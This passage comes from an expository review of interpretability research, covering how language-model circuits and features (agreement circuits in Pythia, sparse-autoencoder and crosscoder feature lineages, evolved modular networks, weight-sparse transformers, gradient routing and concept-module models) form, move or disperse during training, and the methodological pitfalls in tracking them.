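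A description of a model's behaviour can also become inaccurate as training continues. People take longer to read words that are hard to predict, so researchers use language models' probabilities to estimate reading times. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) found that the fit to human reading times peaks early in training and then declines, even though the models keep getting better at predicting text. They linked the turning point to the period when specialised attention heads form. They measured the models' outputs, not how many components produce them. Still, someone who had validated an early checkpoint as a model of human reading could not safely assume that a later, more capable one would fit better.

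### How an early explanation would have aged

A researcher explaining agreement in Pythia-1B at step 2,000, when the model already got 99 percent of the pairs right, would have named several hundred neurons at the subject and two heads in the last layer. The broad outline would probably still have been correct at the end of training: neurons register the subject's number, attention carries it forward, and later neurons adjust the verb. But the list of neurons would have been far too long, and the researcher would have missed the head that mattered most by then, L13H7, because it wasn't among the top five at step 2,000.

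L15H7's score fell from 49 to 4 percent, so anyone who had used it to monitor or control agreement would have lost nearly all of that control. The loss would not have been clear from the model's accuracy.

An explanation from step 18,000 would have held up much better, because L13H7 was already the leading head and 18 of the 21 neurons stayed in the circuit to the end. In seed 3, however, even a list of neurons made at step 50,000 would have been completely out of date by the end of training, although the model still followed the rule.

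The conjecture is about rules that are already readable. Most of the circuits were small by step 18,000, so the changes after that step test it more directly than the large decrease after step 2,000. Between step 18,000 and the end of training, the neuron count fell in five of the 11 runs, stayed the same in one and rose in five. Two of the five increases followed loss spikes. The other three circuits grew by 10 to 34 neurons. This is some evidence of dispersal, but dispersal was no more common than sharpening, and in Pythia-1B it happened while a single head was taking over most of the transport.

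## Following single features through language-model pretraining

The agreement circuit is evidence about only one rule. A sparse autoencoder finds thousands of features at once, so researchers can use it to estimate what fraction of the features present early in training last until the end. Their estimates range from less than 1 percent to well over half. Some of this variation comes from real differences between features, but much of it comes from how researchers decide whether features at two checkpoints are the same.

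### Matching separately trained dictionaries

In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) compared seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, from step 0 to step 143,000. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each checkpoint at each of four layers. For Pythia-160M, each autoencoder has a dictionary of 49,152 features and reconstructs the residual stream at each token from the 32 most active ones.

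Because these autoencoders train independently, feature 500 in one has no connection to feature 500 in the next. Stecher and colleagues therefore matched features by what they respond to. They ran the same 20,000 tokens through both checkpoints and calculated the correlation between the activations of every pair of features. They then chose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation and kept only pairs with a correlation of at least 0.5. A chain of such pairs is a lineage. For example, a lineage could link a plural-noun feature to a feature at the next checkpoint that fires on nearly the same tokens, even if the two point in completely different directions.

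Features that fired widely lasted much longer than features that fired narrowly. In Pythia-160M, 43 percent of the broadest quarter of features at step 1,000 had a lineage that reached the end of training, compared with 0.6 percent of the narrowest quarter. In Pythia-410M, the figures were 38 and 0.4 percent. The researchers counted only features that fired on at least 0.5 percent of tokens, so even the narrow ones are fairly common. The figures don't cover rarer features, such as one for a single surname, which would fire far less often.

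The 43 percent is hard to reconcile with another result from Stecher and colleagues. Pythia-160M had 3,198 active features at step 1,000, so the broadest quarter should contain about 800, and 43 percent of those, or about 340, should have lasted to the end. But they report only 37 lineages present at all six checkpoints from step 1,000 onward. A note in their appendix implies that the smaller count includes only features that met other criteria, which might explain the difference.

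They also report that features appeared, disappeared and reorganised about 40 times as fast in the first 1 percent of training as afterwards. The spacing of the checkpoints inflates this ratio. The first interval covers 1,000 steps and the next covers 9,000, so finding the same number of unmatched features in each comparison would look like a ninefold slowdown.

### About fifty persistent features

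Stecher and colleagues call a lineage a persistent carrier if it is present at four or more of the six checkpoints after step 0. They found 51 carriers in Pythia-160M and 49 in Pythia-410M. In Pythia-160M, 37 of the 51 already existed at step 1,000, when the model still predicted text badly.

Future carriers are hard to pick out at step 1,000. A simple classifier given the firing patterns from that step ranked a future carrier above another feature about four times out of five. But carriers made up only 1.2 percent of the features, and only four of the 37 features the classifier ranked highest were carriers.

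To test whether the carriers matter, the researchers removed all of them at once and measured how much the loss rose above that of a model running on intact autoencoder reconstructions. They repeated this with two other groups of about the same size. One consisted of less persistent features that were also "roots", meaning that their firing patterns contained those of at least ten narrower features. The other consisted of "leaves", which contained no narrower features but fired about as often as the carriers. The table gives the rise in loss in nats, with 95 percent intervals.

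| Features removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent carriers | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Less persistent roots | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Leaves | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

A rise of 0.90 nats cuts the typical probability of the correct next token by about 60 percent. In the larger model, the carriers clearly matter more than the less persistent roots. In the smaller one, the intervals for the two groups overlap widely, and the researchers give no interval for the difference. Removing the leaves also did more damage than removing the less persistent roots in the larger model, but not in the smaller one, so a feature's place in this hierarchy does not consistently predict its importance.

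The carriers that matter most to the loss are mostly the less readable ones. A language model could label 32 of the 51 carriers in Pythia-160M with high or medium confidence, for example as discourse markers or word endings. Removing those 32 raised the loss by only 0.001 nats (−0.31 to 0.17). Removing the other 19, many of which respond to broken characters or fragments of Chinese, Japanese and Korean text, raised it by 0.91 (0.06 to 2.55). This gives little support to the idea that readable features last because the model depends on them.

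### Stable responses and moving directions

A feature has a firing pattern, which is the set of tokens it responds to, and a direction in the residual stream. Stecher and colleagues found that the firing patterns settled first. By step 1,000, the carriers' firing patterns already correlated strongly with their final ones, but their directions were almost unrelated to the final ones. When the researchers replaced the carriers' directions in the finished Pythia-160M with those from step 1,000, the loss rose by 0.96 nats, slightly more than when they removed the carriers.

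The selection of carriers exaggerates this contrast, because a feature counts as a carrier only if its firing pattern matched from one checkpoint to the next, whether or not its direction did. The researchers also had no checkpoint between steps 1,000 and 10,000, so most of the turning could have happened soon after step 1,000.

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) used a different method in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* and also found that directions keep moving. They started each checkpoint's autoencoder from the finished autoencoder of the previous checkpoint, so they could follow a feature by its number. Their main results come from one layer of Pythia-410M. Some features responded to a single token, such as "century", from the start. Some switched to a different token or concept, and others began as noise and gradually came to respond to a concept such as user authentication.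 Features' directions continued to drift after their meanings had settled, and fully stabilised only late in training.

To measure how features form, Xu and colleagues took the 25 tokens in context that activated each feature most strongly in the finished model. At every checkpoint, they calculated how much more alike the model's activations were for those tokens than for random ones. For most features, this difference grew gradually. But because the tokens come from the finished model, the measure covers only features that exist at the end and can't show whether others dispersed during training. They also started each autoencoder from the previous one, which makes continuity more likely, although they report controls suggesting that the convergence is not an artefact.

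If a feature's direction changes but its firing pattern stays the same, the feature has moved rather than dispersed. Noise alone could rotate the code this way in the linear network discussed earlier, but the language model here was also still learning.

The output weights, which turn the last layer's activations into predictions, also change early in training. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies two sets of output weights to Pythia-1B's activations at step 1,000 for "The keys to the cabinet". The weights from the same checkpoint favour "is", while the final weights favour "are". In Pythia-6.9B, a probe could read the subject's number almost perfectly by step 512, when the model's own choice of verb was still at chance. A feature can therefore exist well before it affects the model's answers, so a researcher who relied on those answers would date it too late.

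### One dictionary for all checkpoints

A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by fitting one dictionary to many checkpoints together. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, fitted crosscoders to 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using a middle layer of each model. If $a^\theta(x)$ is the model's activation for token $x$ at checkpoint $\theta$, the crosscoder computes

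$$f(x) = \sigma\left(\sum_\theta W^\theta_{\text{enc}}\,a^\theta(x) + b\right), \qquad \hat a^\theta(x) = W^\theta_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b^\theta$$

where $\sigma$ sets weak activations to zero and $\hat a^\theta(x)$ is the reconstruction. Each feature has one activation per token, shared by all checkpoints, but a separate direction at each checkpoint, stored as a column of $W^\theta_{\text{dec}}$. A sparsity penalty shrinks this column wherever the feature doesn't help the reconstruction, so the column's length indicates how strongly the feature is present.

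Most features followed one of two patterns. Some existed in the random network at step 0 and gradually faded. The others mostly began to form around step 1,000, and a majority of those were present at more than 60 percent of the checkpoints. Only 21 of the 32 checkpoints date from step 1,000 or later, so a feature that formed at step 1,000 had to be present in at least 20 of them to exceed 60 percent.

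The features' directions turned sharply around step 1,000, so that a typical feature's direction afterward was almost at right angles to its direction before. The directions then turned more slowly and stayed noticeably similar to their final ones. The carriers' directions at step 1,000 may have been so useless later because the sharp turn was still under way.

Features can also exchange roles without disappearing. For sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", Ge and colleagues found that features for plural nouns appeared first, then features for phrases such as "near the desk" or their endings. Three of these later features each contributed most to the choice of verb at different points in training, much as attention heads did in the agreement circuit.

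Crosscoders probably overestimate persistence. A feature's activation combines information from all 32 checkpoints, so activity at late checkpoints helps determine whether the feature counts as active at early ones. In a dictionary of limited size, a feature that helps at many checkpoints is also more useful than a brief one. Ge and colleagues checked their measure of strength by training a probe at each checkpoint to predict when a feature was active. The longer a feature's column was at a checkpoint, the smaller the probe's error there, with an average correlation of −0.87. This is good evidence that the information was present, but an autoencoder fitted to that checkpoint alone might not have found the same feature.

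Survival rates also depend on which checkpoints researchers include. For Pythia-1B, He and colleagues fitted a similar shared dictionary to the model's output weights instead of its activations. They found that 24 percent of the features peaked early and then decayed when they included the checkpoints nearest initialisation, but only 0.02 percent did when they started at step 256.

If a study uses too few checkpoints, a feature that is only temporarily absent can seem to have disappeared permanently. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) compared Pythia checkpoints after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. For one feature, which responds to the word piece "man", 52 percent of its total effect occurred at the first checkpoint, 1 percent at the second and 46 percent at the third. A study that stopped at 4 billion tokens would have concluded that the feature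 had disappeared. The paper also found that features shifted from single word pieces to broader groups, such as nouns formed from verbs, even after the model's accuracy had stopped improving.

### Whether new features crowd the old ones

One argument for dispersal is that a model has limited capacity, so if it keeps learning features, new ones must share neurons with old ones (superposition), which makes them all harder to separate.

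The argument goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022). In one experiment, a network had to pass five features through two dimensions and reconstruct them. When all the features were always active, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90 percent of the time, the network kept all five by arranging their directions in a pentagon. Reading one feature then picks up 31 percent of each neighbouring feature, but this usually doesn't matter because neighbours are rarely active together.

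That experiment varied how rare the features were, not how long training lasted. The capacity argument predicts dispersal only if the number of features also keeps growing during training. Stecher and colleagues found no such growth. In the three layers of Pythia-160M where their autoencoders worked throughout, the number of active features was 2,440 at step 1,000, 2,768 at step 10,000 and 2,371 at the end. But their method could easily have missed growth. It counts only features that fire on at least 0.5 percent of tokens, and an autoencoder that uses 32 features per token can have at most 6,400 of these. It leaves out rarer features, which superposition should accommodate most easily.

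Ge and colleagues measured crowding more directly, by adapting a formula from the toy models. The dimensionality of a feature $i$ is

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j(\hat W_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

where $W_i$ is the feature's column in the crosscoder and $\hat W_i$ is the same column scaled to a length of 1. A feature at right angles to all the others has a dimensionality of 1. In the pentagon, each feature has 2/5, so the five together account for both dimensions. Uneven crowding lowers the total. For instance, two equally long features that lie 45 degrees apart in a plane have 2/3 each, which adds up to only 1.33 of the two dimensions.

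The total dimensionality fell and then rose around step 1,000, eventually reaching about 70 percent of the available dimensions in Pythia-160M. Ge and colleagues suggest that training compressed the random network's features to make room for new ones. If so, features were most crowded early on and later spread more evenly through the space, though they still shared it. This counts against a steady loss of separability as the model learns more. However, the total depends on the size of the dictionary, and it measures overlap between directions, not how many neurons each feature involves. Researchers did count the neurons involved in the agreement circuit, and found that the number fell.

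### Why a feature can lose its match

If a feature at one checkpoint has no match at the next, the model may have stopped encoding it, the feature may have changed direction or split, or the next autoencoder may have missed it. A change in direction can hide a match only from methods that compare directions, so Stecher and colleagues compared firing patterns instead.

Splitting is harder to deal with. Suppose a feature fires on 10 percent of tokens and splits into two that each cover half of those tokens. If activations are either on or off, each new feature has a correlation of 0.69 with the original, and the matching rule records one survival and one birth. If the feature splits into four equal parts, the correlation drops to 0.48, and the rule records one death and four births. A sparse autoencoder gives every feature a single direction, so it can't show a feature spreading over more neurons.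 Dispersal would appear, if at all, as splitting, which the survival statistics could easily record as replacement. Splitting can also come from the dictionary itself, and Barez and colleagues list splitting among the known problems of sparse autoencoders.

The matching rule can also link unrelated features. If features A and B have a correlation of 0.5, and so do B and C, the correlation between A and C can be anywhere from −0.5 to 1. This is probably not a serious problem for the carriers, because their firing patterns at step 1,000 correlated strongly with their final ones.

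Missed features may be the largest source of error. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on identical activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. Each autoencoder had 131,000 features, but only 30 percent were shared across seeds. Stecher and colleagues use autoencoders that keep a fixed number of the most active features, and this type depended on the seed more than an older type did.

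Such errors compound over a long lineage. A feature has to pass five comparisons to survive from step 1,000 to the end of training. If each new autoencoder finds an unchanged feature again with probability $p$, a fraction $p^5$ of the lineages would survive even if the model had stopped changing at step 1,000. For $p = 0.3$, that fraction is 0.24 percent. A survival rate of 0.6 percent would result from a $p$ of about 0.36, and a rate of 43 percent from a $p$ of about 0.84.

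Autoencoder failures alone could therefore explain nearly all the apparent deaths among narrow features. The same errors would also make the survival rates for broad features too low. The calculation is rough because the 30 percent comes from a different model, dictionary and matching criterion. A feature that two autoencoders have already found is also probably easier to find a third time.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, provide more direct evidence that autoencoders find some features more reliably than others. They estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in an independently trained autoencoder. Features that seldom reappeared mostly responded to rare surface forms in the text and had little effect on reconstruction or prediction. Broad features may therefore seem to last longer partly because autoencoders find them more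 reliably.

An unstable feature can still reflect real structure in the model. For example, the modular addition network represents numbers as points around circles, and each circle lies in a plane. One autoencoder might describe that plane with a horizontal and a vertical axis, while another might use two diagonals, and both would be correct. In a synthetic model with known features, Gerasimov and colleagues found that autoencoders trained with different seeds could recover the same low-dimensional space but divide it into different features. By tracking such spaces through training instead of single features, researchers could avoid some mistaken conclusions that a structure has disappeared.

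Changes during an autoencoder's training can also look like development in the language model. Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, kept Pythia-160M's weights fixed and followed autoencoders as they trained on one of its layers for 20,000 steps. Yang measured purity, which is how consistently a feature responds to one part of speech. Features in the top tenth at step 1,000 had an average purity of 0.82 at the end, compared with 0.47 for the bottom tenth and 0.22 by chance. This pattern came from the autoencoders' training, though it resembles features being settled early in the language model's training. When a feature is readable at one checkpoint of a language model and muddled at the next, the cause may therefore be a difference in how the two autoencoders trained.

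In the last layer of Pythia-160M, the number of active features fell from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000, while the model's overall loss kept improving. Stecher and colleagues found that the layer's activations had come to occupy far fewer dimensions and that the autoencoder could no longer represent them. Replacing the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction harmed the finished model more than replacing them with their average. Training the autoencoder ten times as long produced 38 active features instead of 37. The layer had changed, but the drop in active features doesn't measure how many features the model lost.

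A simple control would be to train two autoencoders with different seeds on the same checkpoint and match their features by the same rule. The share that matched would show how much apparent turnover to expect when the model hasn't changed. Stecher and colleagues repeated their analysis from other random initialisations and found that the number of carriers varied by at most 12 percent, but the same features may not have recurred. For a single unmatched feature, researchers could train a probe at the later checkpoint to predict which tokens used to activate it. If the probe failed, the model would probably have stopped encoding the feature, at least along a single direction.

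### Several valid explanations of one network

Even an exhaustive search can find several different explanations of the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on logical functions so that they could test every candidate explanation. One network computed exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute this as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A".

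Méloux and colleagues found many subnetworks that reproduced the whole network's answers without error, and several consistent interpretations of the units in a single subnetwork. They also tested two candidate algorithms by changing each algorithm's intermediate values and making the corresponding changes to the network's activations. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, each at more than one location in the network.

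If several circuits explain one checkpoint equally well, a search at the next checkpoint may return a different one even though the network hasn't changed, which would look as if the rule had moved. Low overlap between circuits is therefore weak evidence that a rule has moved, unless researchers also show that the old circuit no longer works. High overlap, as in Pythia-1B's agreement circuit, is more informative. The size of the smallest sufficient circuit is less affected by this problem, because several circuits can share the same minimum size. Researchers don't know how many equally good circuits a language model has for a typical rule, because they can't test every possible circuit.

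## Networks trained to stay modular or sparse, and what happens when the pressure is removed

The most direct evidence on the conjecture's "unless" clause would come from experiments that apply a pressure towards separability and then remove it. The closest experiments come from research on evolution, which tried to explain why living things have many modules, such as organs and signalling pathways, while simulated evolution usually produces non-modular networks. Most of the networks in these experiments change by mutation and selection instead of gradient descent.

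### Circuits that evolve towards changing goals

In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon began a series of simulations in which small logic circuits evolved to compute a given function. The circuits were made of NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) describes a typical result. Evolution towards the single goal (x XOR y) AND (w XOR z), where XOR means exclusive or, produced a compact circuit of 10 gates with no separate parts. When the goal alternated every 20 generations between this function and a version with OR in place of AND, the circuits had 11 gates in three groups. Two each computed an XOR, and the third combined their results.

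Once the goal stops changing, modular circuits quickly evolve into non-modular ones. Kashtan and colleagues give two reasons: non-modular circuits are far more numerous, and they usually score better, because there are so many possible connections between two modules that at least one almost always improves the circuit. Only the first reason applies to the rotations of the linear network discussed earlier, which all had the same loss.

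A circuit that loses its modules this way still satisfies the same goal, so this is not replacement. It doesn't quite fit the definition of dispersal either, because the whole circuit becomes smaller even though each XOR becomes harder to isolate now that the two share gates. Counting gates alone would suggest that the circuit had become sharper.

Kashtan, Parter and colleagues (2009), in *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity*, measured the effect of changing goals. They simulated four populations of 1,000 circuits, each population in its own locality, with some migration between neighbours. The localities either all had the same goal or had different goals built from the same parts. In half of the scenarios, a randomly chosen population died out every 100 generations, and migrants replaced it.

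They measured modularity by finding the best division of each circuit into groups, then comparing the number of connections inside the groups with the number expected by chance. On their normalised scale, circuits without modules score close to 0, and modular circuits typically score above 0.3.

| Goals | No extinctions | Extinction every 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| The same in every locality | 0.15 | 0.14 |
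| Different, with shared parts | 0.16 | 0.40 |

Modules evolved only when goals differed between localities and local populations also died out. Surviving lineages had moved into newly emptied localities about once every 260 generations, so their goals kept changing. Without extinctions, a successful move happened less than once every 10,000 generations. Modularity was highest with an extinction about every 20 generations and declined gradually as extinctions became rarer. The modular circuits solved their tasks perfectly but needed one extra gate on average, which slightly lowered their fitness. When a circuit evolves towards a single goal, the extra gate has no benefit to offset this loss.

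### A model with an exact solution

To find out why modules appear and disappear, Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues simplified the network to a single matrix $A$ that turns an input $v$ into an output $Av$. Its fitness is

$$F(A) = F_0 - \lVert AV - U\rVert^2 - \varepsilon\lVert A\rVert^2$$

where $F_0$ is the maximum benefit, the columns of $V$ are the inputs, the columns of $U$ are the desired outputs and $\varepsilon$ is a small number. The matrix moves steadily up the slope of $F$. This is the same as gradient descent on a squared error with weight decay of strength $\varepsilon$, so the results also apply to a very simple trained network.

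Suppose a network with two inputs and two outputs must turn $(1,1)$ into $(1,1)$. The first output is $a_{11}+a_{12}$, so any two weights that add up to 1 will work. In the modular solution, each output copies its own input. Two weights are 1, two are 0, and the sum of squares is 2. If each output instead averages both inputs, all four weights are 0.5 and the sum of squares is 1, so weight decay favours the average.

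A second goal, mapping $(1,-1)$ to itself, requires $a_{11}-a_{12}=1$. Only the modular solution satisfies both goals. If the goals alternate fast enough, the network moves towards that solution, although neither goal alone would lead there.

If the first goal then stays fixed, the error no longer depends on the difference between $a_{11}$ and $a_{12}$. Only weight decay acts on that difference, so it shrinks as $e^{-2\varepsilon t}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the two weights change from 1 and 0 to about 0.68 and 0.31 after 50 units of time, and to 0.57 and 0.43 after 100.

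Kashtan and colleagues found the same decay in networks with three inputs and three outputs. They let modular networks evolve under changing goals, then stopped changing the goals and averaged the results over 20 goals. Modularity declined over a typical time of $1/\varepsilon$. In one example, the modular solution had a cost of $5\varepsilon$, compared with $3.7\varepsilon$ for the best solution to a fixed goal. They also proved that in this model the best solution to a fixed goal always has a lower cost than the modular one.

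Modules form much faster than they decay. Under alternating goals, they form in roughly one unit of time, so with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ they take about a hundred times as long to decay as to form. A researcher who checked a network soon after the pressure ended could easily mistake its structure for a stable one. The decay time also limits how slowly the goals can change. If each goal lasts much longer than $1/\varepsilon$, the network behaves as if its goal were constant.

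The structure in this example disappears when the pressure stops, but the rule is replaced rather than dispersed. Given the input $(1,-1)$, the modular network outputs $(1,-1)$ and the averaging network outputs $(0,0)$. The two rules give the same answer on the only input still used in training. A network with one matrix can't disperse a rule without changing it, because the matrix alone determines the answers. A two-layer linear network can, as in the earlier rotation example.

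The example also shows that varied data can preserve a structure without any special penalty. If every training batch contained both inputs, only the modular solution would fit them, and weight decay would shrink it slightly. But variety doesn't help if the goals have nothing in common. When Kashtan and colleagues alternated between randomly chosen goals, the network usually failed to find a good solution to either.

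### Costs that separate and costs that mix

Modules can also evolve under a fixed goal if selection penalises connection length. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, evolved networks to detect whether the left and right halves of an eight-pixel input both contained one of a set of patterns. In one treatment, selection depended only on accuracy. In the other, it also favoured networks with a smaller sum of squared connection lengths, but this second criterion applied only a quarter of the time. Each treatment had 50 runs of 25,000 generations.

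| | Accuracy only | Accuracy and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median modularity | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with a unit that solves each half perfectly | 0% | 39% |
| Median accuracy | 98% | 100% |

(The modularity scores are not on the same scale as those in the extinction experiments.)

Clune and colleagues then searched for the most accurate network at every combination of cost and modularity. Networks with perfect accuracy existed throughout this range, which helps explain why selecting for accuracy alone did not produce modules. But among the perfect networks with low cost, modularity rose as cost fell. Selecting for low cost therefore moved the population into a region where modules were common, without directly rewarding modularity.

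These modules were useful when the task changed. Networks that had evolved with a connection cost needed a median of 3 generations to switch from detecting patterns on both sides to detecting a pattern on either side, compared with 65 for networks that had evolved without it. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) found that connection costs also lead modules to form a hierarchy. Without the cost, no hierarchy evolved, even when the task was hierarchical.

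A penalty creates modules here but destroys them in the work by Kashtan and colleagues, probably because the penalties apply to different things. A penalty on gates favours circuits that use one gate for two purposes, and a penalty on squared weights favours splitting a signal over several connections. A penalty on connections discourages both the extra links that join modules and the extra links that split a signal.

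In the two-input example, the averaging network needs four connections, while the modular one needs only two. A network in which both outputs copy the first input also has two, so the number of connections doesn't distinguish it from the modular network. Total connection length would distinguish them if each output sat opposite its own input. Clune and colleagues nevertheless found that penalizing the number of connections worked about as well as penalizing their length in their larger networks.

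A penalty on the absolute values of the weights resists rotation, but it doesn't necessarily protect modules either. Suppose a network must turn the input $(1,2)$ into the output $(1,2)$. The modular solution has weights of 1 and 1, which total 2. If both outputs read the second input, with weights of 0.5 and 1, the total is only 1.5. This second network is just as sparse, but it isn't modular. Kashtan and colleagues report that replacing the squared penalty with absolute values led to similar conclusions in their model.

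How weights change can matter as much as the objective. *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* compares mutations that add a random number to a weight with mutations that multiply the weight by a random number. Adding makes all weights drift at the same rate. Multiplying leaves a weight of zero unchanged and a small weight small, so networks accumulate near-zero connections. When the goals were modular, only multiplication led to modular networks. Gradient descent adds its updates, so it doesn't keep small weights small in this way.

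Clune and colleagues evolved networks without a connection cost, but made mutations that removed a connection ten times as likely as mutations that added one. The networks still ended up with no fewer connections and no modules, presumably because selection for accuracy counteracted the bias.

There is some evidence from real organisms. According to Clune and colleagues, *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* found that the networks of chemical reactions in bacteria are more modular in species whose environments change more often. This is only a correlation, and bacteria in changeable environments may differ from other bacteria in many other ways.

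The work on connection costs shows that penalizing connections produces separable structure. But Clune and colleagues compared populations that evolved with the cost to populations that evolved without it, and they did not change the cost when they changed the task. Testing the conjecture would require removing the cost after the modules had formed. Mutations would probably then erode the modules, because many networks without modules also perform the task perfectly. This prediction is based on the map of possible networks, not on an experiment.

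### Transformers with almost all weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformer language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After every update, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. Training started with all weights in use, and they gradually lowered the number allowed to be nonzero, down to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. The optimiser still tracked the gradients of all weights, so a weight at zero could return if an update made it large enough.

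This resembles the repeated projection in RuleNet, except that nobody specifies the form of the rules. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily spread a concept over many parts of the residual stream, which creates pressure to keep each concept in few places.

To measure the result, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks that require the model to choose between two continuations. For example, a Python string that opens with a single quotation mark must also close with one. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still do the task well when everything else was fixed at its average activation. They measured a circuit's size by counting its nonzero weights. At the same pretraining loss, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary, dense one. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on its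 task.

The circuit for closing strings is small enough to describe completely:

1. In the first layer, one neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string.
3. The sign of the copied value determines which closing mark the model predicts.

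The circuit uses nine connections. Its two neurons and the relevant parts of the attention head have 41 connections in total, so they are not completely isolated from the rest of the model, but a person could check all 41.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list would dilute this average, and the model did fail on long nested lists. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way, which suggests that they use a similar method, though it is harder to find in them.

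When the total number of weights is fixed, making a model sparser raises its loss. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights lowers its loss and improves its circuits, but a sparse model still needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues have not scaled sparse models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. Even in sparse models, the circuits for harder tasks spread some concepts over several nodes that also do other work. The researchers suggest that a little superposition may be advantageous.

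*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests whether each nonzero weight has its own explanation in several models, including a sparse and a dense model trained on the same kind of simple stories. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had one, far more than in the dense models.

These comparisons are strong evidence that the constraint makes circuits smaller, but they compare two finished models, so they don't show that a readable circuit would disperse if the constraint ended. If training continued without the step that sets weights to zero, many of those weights would start to grow at once, because changing them would lower the loss. The circuit for closing strings could still survive. The model already closes strings almost perfectly, so the new weights could do little to reduce the loss on that task and might improve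 performance on other tasks instead.

But if other neurons also came to carry the type of quotation mark, weight decay would favour reading it from all of them. Researchers could test this by continuing to train two copies of a sparse model, one with the sparsity constraint and one without. If the conjecture is right, only the unconstrained copy would come to need more connections for the same accuracy on the task.

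Some structures might last after the pressure is removed. The ability that Anand and colleagues produced by resetting word embeddings persisted after the resets stopped, although they measured only accuracy.

Gao and colleagues also studied an existing dense model by training a sparse one alongside it, with linear maps called bridges that translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to predict the other mark. The same method had a weaker effect on a second task. These results are preliminary, but they suggest that a dense model can hold a concept along a direction that researchers can find and use, even if the circuit around it is much larger.

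### Choosing where a concept is learned

A different approach is to decide in advance which part of the network will learn a concept. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes how to do this by controlling the gradients that update the weights. The developer labels some of the training data, such as all documents about medicine, and chooses a region of the network to learn from it. The network processes these documents as usual, but during the backward pass a mask multiplies gradients by 1 inside the region and by 0 outside it, so only that region learns from them. Masks can also use values between 0 and 1, and labels can apply to single words instead of whole documents.

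Suppose two units each have an activation of 1 on a medical text, their outgoing weights are 0.2 and 0.3, and the output should be 1. Ordinary gradient descent would raise both weights by 0.25, to 0.45 and 0.55. If a mask blocks the gradient to the second weight, the first rises to 0.7 to make up the whole difference. Both outputs are correct, but with the mask, everything the network has learned from this text is in the first weight.

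If the developer then removes the mask and continues training on the same text, the error is already zero, so it doesn't change either weight. Weight decay still slowly makes the weights equal, because 0.5 and 0.5 have a smaller sum of squares than 0.7 and 0.3. The modular solution in the model by Kashtan and colleagues decayed in the same way. In this example, the mask determines where learning happens but doesn't keep the result there after it is removed.

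The separation also depends on the labels, because if unlabelled documents contain the same medical facts, the rest of the network can learn the facts from them. The mask leaves the forward computation unchanged, so later layers can use whatever the chosen region produces. Deleting the region would therefore test both whether the network had stored the facts elsewhere and whether other abilities had come to depend on the region.

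### A language model built around named concepts

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger model, Steerling-8B, under pressure towards readable structure. It has 8 billion parameters and generates text by filling in masked words. They first built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and a program that used these concepts to label over a trillion tokens of training text.

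A concept module sits between the main body of the transformer and the final step that turns activations into predictions. It expresses the activations as a sum of contributions from named concepts and a remainder for everything the concepts don't cover. The score of a candidate word $y$ is $h^\top W_y$, where $h$ is the final activation and $W_y$ is that word's list of weights. Since the score is linear in $h$, it is also a sum, with one term for each concept and one for the remainder. A researcher can see exactly how much each concept added to the score and can strengthen or remove that concept.

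The remainder matters because a model could put most of its information there and make little use of the named concepts. The design builds on earlier models that combined known concepts with an unnamed channel and used an additional loss to keep the two at right angles, so that the unnamed channel would hold different information.

Madsen and colleagues compared models with and without the concept module over a thousandfold range of training computation. The module had a small effect on how performance improved with computation, and this effect stayed the same in larger training runs. With more computation, the models predicted concepts more accurately, separated known from unknown information more cleanly and relied more on concepts than on the remainder. Steerling-8B came within about 10 percent of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times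 as much computation.

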